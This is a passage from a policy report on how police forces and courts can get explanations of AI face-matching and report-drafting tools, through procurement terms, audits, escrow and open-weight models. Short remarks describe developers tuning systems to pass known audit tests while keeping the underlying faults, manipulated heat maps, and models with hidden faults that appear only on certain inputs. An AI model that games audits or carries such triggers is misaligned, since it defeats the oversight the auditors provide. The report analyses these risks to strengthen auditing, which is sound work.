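**Access to the exact system** would probably be the most useful. The expert could first submit the original photograph to check that the same lists come back, then try other photographs of Fat Daddy and edited versions of the original. If small changes in lighting moved Miles from eighth place to thirtieth, a jury would have good reason to distrust his rank. The expert would need the 2021 versions of both programs and the database. If the old database no longer exists, the expert could still answer part of the question by comparing the photograph directly with the images on the two lists.

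If the expert also had the weights, they could calculate attributions and decide more quickly which edits to try. But an expert who presented a heat map in court would have to defend the method, and the prosecution could respond with a different map made by another method. In Miles's case, even a perfect map would only help explain why the software linked him to an Instagram photograph, and couldn't show who shot McPherson.

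None of the orders in *Arteaga*, *Pickett* or *Miles* mentions a network's weights or gradients. Arteaga's expert said he needed to understand the model and its training data, but the thirteen requests include neither the weights nor that data. After *Miles*, a New Jersey judge would probably treat weights as proprietary information and apply the *Pickett* test. Courts in other states could take a different approach.

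### The proposed federal rule

Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence in federal courts to meet the standard for expert testimony, as Stone explains in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*. Whoever offers the evidence would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the system uses reliable methods and has applied them reliably to the case.

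The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports the Justice Department's argument that Rule 702, the existing rule on experts, already covers AI evidence. The American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant. In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance the proposal, and in June its parent committee sent it back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports plans for a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

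The rule would not have helped Miles. It would apply only in federal courts and only to machine output that someone offers as evidence, so it wouldn't cover a face search that prosecutors treat as a lead and leave out of the trial.

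## What can a police force ask for when it buys?

In *Arteaga*, the New Jersey robbery case, prosecutors said they could not obtain material that a court had ordered them to hand over. The police might have avoided this by making the vendor's cooperation a condition of the purchase. A force has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still choose another product. It can ask for test queries, heat maps, an expert inspection or even the weights, and what it asks for determines which attribution methods anyone can use later.

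### How police buy AI now

In September 2026, the US Interior Department announced plans to buy six accounts from Clearview AI, which matches faces against a large collection of images from open sources. The accounts are for investigating missing and murdered Indigenous people, human trafficking and internet crimes against children. Will (2026), in *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*, reports that the department wants a fixed-price contract and expects the product to help staff "rapidly identify and locate" victims and suspects. Will mentions no right to test or inspect the software, or to get an explanation of a match.

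The notice was sole-source, meaning that the department planned to buy from one company without a full competition. The department published it on a Friday and gave other companies until noon the following Tuesday to show that they could supply the same service. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the department's Bureau of Indian Affairs had already been using Clearview for months. A buyer that already relies on a product and gives rivals so little time has little leverage to demand unusual terms.

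Some forces try a product before buying it. The US Park Police, also part of the Interior Department, piloted Clearview in April 2020 and stopped using it that June. During a trial, a force can submit edited photographs, check whether the software returns scores, and decline to buy it if it doesn't. But if officers use a trial account in real cases, the vendor may not be under contract to keep records for a later court case.

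Buyers may also deal with a middleman. Vought (2025), the head of the White House budget office, warns federal agencies in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* that what a reseller of a language model can disclose depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A police force that buys Axon's drafting tool has the same difficulty, because another company makes the language model and Axon can't promise gradients that its supplier won't provide.

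### What a buyer learns from independent tests

A force can learn a lot about face-matching software without access to its internals. Companies submit their software to NIST, the US standards institute, which runs it on large collections of photographs and measures how often it misses the right person or returns a wrong one. Buyers can then compare many products tested under the same conditions.

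NIST's test results apply to the kinds of photographs it used. In October 2024, Europol signed a contract for NeoFace Watch, NEC's face-matching software, which it uses in a unit that investigates child sexual exploitation. According to Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, Europol supported its choice with two NIST studies. In one of them, NIST said it had not used "wild images" from the internet or surveillance cameras, the kinds Europol would be searching with. In a related NIST report, NEC's algorithm had an error rate of up to 38% on photographs taken in poor light.

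NEC told Computer Weekly that NIST's latest tests ranked its product the most accurate in the world. Software can be more accurate than all its competitors and still do badly on dark photographs. The EU's data protection supervisor asked Europol to run a six-month pilot to set an acceptable accuracy threshold and reduce false matches. The supervisor also warned that the software might be less accurate on children, and Europol excluded those under 12.

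A test on the right kind of photographs measures how often the software makes mistakes, but it doesn't explain a particular match. To investigate one match, the force can edit the photograph and compare the faces again, but only if the contract lets it rerun the software and see the scores.

### Why auditors want more than queries

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones will expose a fault. They also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of filters around it. A developer who knows what the auditors will test can correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. With access to the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, examine the model's internal mechanisms and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities.

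These are strong reasons to want white-box access for finding unknown faults, but weaker ones for explaining a single face match. Casper and colleagues say black-box explanation methods are often unreliable, but CorrRISE, which only needs to query the system, nearly equalled the best gradient method in Zhang and Günther's tests. White-box maps can also mislead, and a dishonest developer can manipulate them.

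Customers usually get the least access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different groups typically have. A company's own staff have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Users and independent researchers have only black-box access. A police force that wants more access generally has to negotiate for it.

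In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy the most advanced AI, with stricter requirements for high-stakes uses. Charnock and colleagues (2026) match access to risk. They suggest that black-box tests may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results. A force could likewise ask for more from a face matcher that leads to arrests than from software that sorts its emails. Casper co-wrote both papers, so they don't independently support Casper's earlier argument.

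### Six arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Attribution methods | Who can check the result | Risk to the vendor | Main cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and many test queries | Perturbation methods and estimated gradients | Anyone with access to the same version | Slow copying of the model | Query fees and staff time |
| Gradient or heat-map interface | Gradient methods, plus any others the vendor runs | The force can check gradients, but not most relevance scores | Faster copying and easier evasion | Development of the interface |
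| Copy on police premises | Same as for test queries | Any expert the force admits | Someone may extract the weights | Hardware and maintenance |
| Expert inspection in a secure room | All | Another expert admitted on the same terms | Leaks through the expert | Fees for the expert and the vendor's time |
| Weights in escrow | All, once released | Experts approved by the court | Leaks by the holder or after release | A deposit for every version |
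| Open-weight or in-house model | All, at any time | Anyone for open weights; experts the force admits for in-house models | No secret weights to lose, but a closed vendor loses the sale | Building, testing and maintaining the system |

**Test queries** are the cheapest option. For face matching, the contract should require a function that compares any two photographs and returns an unrounded score, even when the score is below the match threshold. Software licences often forbid reverse engineering, so the contract should also expressly allow these tests and the use of their results in court.

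A force can estimate how many queries it needs. If it expects 50 disputed matches a year and runs CorrRISE three times on each with 500 masks, it needs 75,000 comparisons a year, which would take about 42 hours at two seconds each. In the experiments that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, copying a deep image network without gradients took 20 million queries, more than 250 times as many. Copying a face matcher might take fewer queries, but a vendor could allow 75,000 comparisons and still block anyone who tried to run millions.

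**A gradient interface** would mean the force didn't have to estimate gradients, and it could check the ones it received by making a few small edits to the input. It couldn't check finished LRP maps this way. The vendor would have to build an interface for either one, and would probably charge for it.

**A copy on police premises** removes the vendor's limit on queries, but the force normally still can't read the weights. Its main advantage is that nobody can change the software without the force knowing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that with a remote service, "silent provider updates" can make a result impossible to reproduce. A force should keep every version that contributed to an arrest until the case and any appeals are over.

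An inspection can give an expert what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets the expert run any calculation on the model but not copy its parameters. The expert could calculate the maps, test them on edited photographs and leave with only the results.

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including on-site review rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. They also note that AI companies have given evaluators from less than a week to more than 20 working days. The expert needs time to set up the software and investigate unexpected results, even though a heat map may take minutes to compute. The confidentiality agreement must also let the expert testify, or the inspection will be useless in court.

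Even a thorough inspection requires some trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and write that only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A police expert can reduce the risk of examining the wrong model by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file changes. This helps only if the vendor also recorded the file's fingerprint when the police ran the original search, so that the two can be compared.

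**Escrow** means that a neutral company holds the network's weights and releases them under agreed conditions, such as a court order. This postpones the dispute over secrecy until someone needs the weights. If the police in *Arteaga* had bought their software with escrow, the judges would have had a specific file to release or protect. The vendor has to deposit every version, along with the network's design and the code that prepares each photograph. Someone should also test each deposit by reproducing a few known scores, because a missing file might otherwise go unnoticed until the trial.

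Most forces should ask first for test queries and preserved versions. These are enough to test whether a suspected feature affected a score, and a defence expert can repeat the test. For systems that lead to arrests, it is worth also asking for inspection or escrow, because an expert may need the weights to find a fault that nobody thought to test for. A gradient interface is harder to justify for face matching, since it requires new software and the best maps made from queries alone are nearly as good.

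### Would a vendor agree?

AI companies have recently given outsiders far more access than police customers usually get. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR and three other organisations. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

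These agreements show that a company can open valuable models to outsiders without giving up control of them. They are also a useful precedent for publication, because a police force could accept narrow redactions but refuse the vendor a veto.

But the evaluators are looking for dangers in some of the world's most closely watched models, and both companies have strong reasons to reassure governments and the public. A small police force that buys a few licences has much less influence. It could gain some by buying jointly with other forces, which could share the cost of one inspection. In Britain, forces can also cite *Bridges*, which made them responsible for checking their software for bias even if the supplier keeps its data secret.

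Besides reducing secrecy, giving evaluators access takes up the vendor's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate an evaluation and following common standards to shorten negotiations. A vendor with dozens of police customers would probably prefer one agreed procedure to dozens of separate requests.

### Contract terms that already exist

Buyers in Europe can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding, and the Commission says they don't represent its official position. The standard clauses go further than the AI Act's duties on suppliers, for example by giving the buyer the technical documentation and a right to audit. The optional parts add duties to explain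 individual outputs.

Article 6, the standard transparency clause, requires the system to be transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output. The annex for specific measures is blank, so a force that wanted a heat map or a comparison function, for example, would have to add that requirement itself.

Article 14 is optional and much stronger. It requires the supplier to provide the information needed to "explain how the AI System produced a particular output", and to give affected people a chance to verify this. The force may share that information with them where necessary. A further optional paragraph lists the source code, the datasets and the reasons for choosing "a particular model and its parameters". It does not list the parameters themselves, so a force that wants the weights should name them explicitly.

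Sanchez-Graells's *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* criticised the explanation clause in an earlier version of the model clauses for focusing on technical explanations and not requiring intelligible outputs. The current version partly addresses this criticism by requiring a "clear and meaningful explanation", but it doesn't specify how to judge whether a heat map meets that standard.

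Article 20 lets the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The buyer can send an independent auditor, visit the supplier's premises, interview staff and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The audit is meant to check compliance with the contract, so a force that wants an expert to run calculations on the weights should add that right.

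*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets purchasing rules for US federal agencies. Contracts must let an agency regularly test a system on the agency's own data, which the vendor can't see and which resembles the data in actual use. This would avoid the mismatch in Europol's evidence. Vendors must also provide "the access and time necessary" for independent evaluation. An agency could use this wording to demand test queries, but the wording doesn't specify access to weights or gradients.

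The same memo defines explainability as an agency's "ability to provide evidence or reasons for system output", but it only encourages agencies to seek documentation that supports this ability, where appropriate. It also encourages them to require performance standards for new versions and a return to the old version if the new one fails. The rules cover contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, so they should apply to a new Clearview contract at the Interior Department. They don't bind city or state police, though those forces can copy the terms.

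For language models, Vought's December 2025 memo tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as "specific model weights". Agencies must request documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's training, risks and test results. They may also ask about features that make a model cite its sources. In a drafting tool, such a feature could point officers to the relevant part of the transcript.

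Another proposed federal clause has narrowed during drafting. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) describes a March version that would have overridden vendors' standard commercial terms on AI. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June version covers only contracts in which a language model processes government data. Its duties would extend to the model's developer, even if the government bought the product from someone else. Extending duties to developers could help buyers of drafting tools obtain explanations, but the proposal is about protecting data and would not cover a face matcher.

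International guidance for police is less specific. *Decoding Transparency* (2026), from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), builds on a toolkit for responsible AI that UNICRI and INTERPOL launched in 2024. It draws on interviews with 52 people and identifies vendor restrictions as a common obstacle to openness. It recommends that forces "embed transparency clauses in vendor contracts", but its summary doesn't set out what the clauses should require. A force that follows this advice could start with Article 14 of the EU clauses and add terms for the access it needs.

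### Open-weight and in-house models

A force can avoid the argument over access by using a model whose weights are public. The force's experts could then run every attribution method, and a defence expert could repeat the calculations without the maker's permission. The force could also draft reports with an open language model on its own computers, so recordings would stay on its premises.

An open model may be less accurate. Suppose a closed face matcher returns a wrong candidate in 0.5% of searches where the right person is missing, while an open one does so in 2%. In 10,000 such searches, the closed matcher would produce 50 false leads and the open one 200, and the extra 150 would outweigh the benefit of better explanations. The difference could also be small or favour the open model, so a force should test both on photographs like its own before deciding. The licence matters too, since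 some published face networks are only for research.

Open language models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. That gap may matter little for turning a transcript into a report, particularly if an officer checks every sentence. A force would need to compare the number of errors in drafts from open and closed models.

Security is the other main objection. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs call American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

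Running a model on a computer with no outside connection would prevent it from sending police data to its maker. The model could still have a hidden fault that appears only with certain inputs, and even experts with the weights might miss it. The concern is therefore reasonable for police work. But it applies to where the models come from rather than to open weights, and the chairs themselves recommend developing more American open models.

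Publishing weights also makes it easier to create photographs that fool the system, because anyone can calculate the gradients. A force could reduce this risk by training its own model and keeping the weights private. It would then have full access, but would need staff to build and test the system and maintain it for years.

Europol's experience shows that owning a model isn't enough to make it explainable. In 2021, it began developing seven models to sort messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that police had broken into. Inspectors from the data protection supervisor found almost no documentation from the models' development. Europol had also failed to consider the risks of bias and statistical inaccuracy. It never used the models in investigations.

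In-house models can also remain closed to the people they affect. Europol has refused to release documents about its AI programme, including model cards, often citing public security. A suspect who wants to know why a police-built model flagged them could therefore face the same refusal as with a commercial product, even though the police have all of the model's weights.
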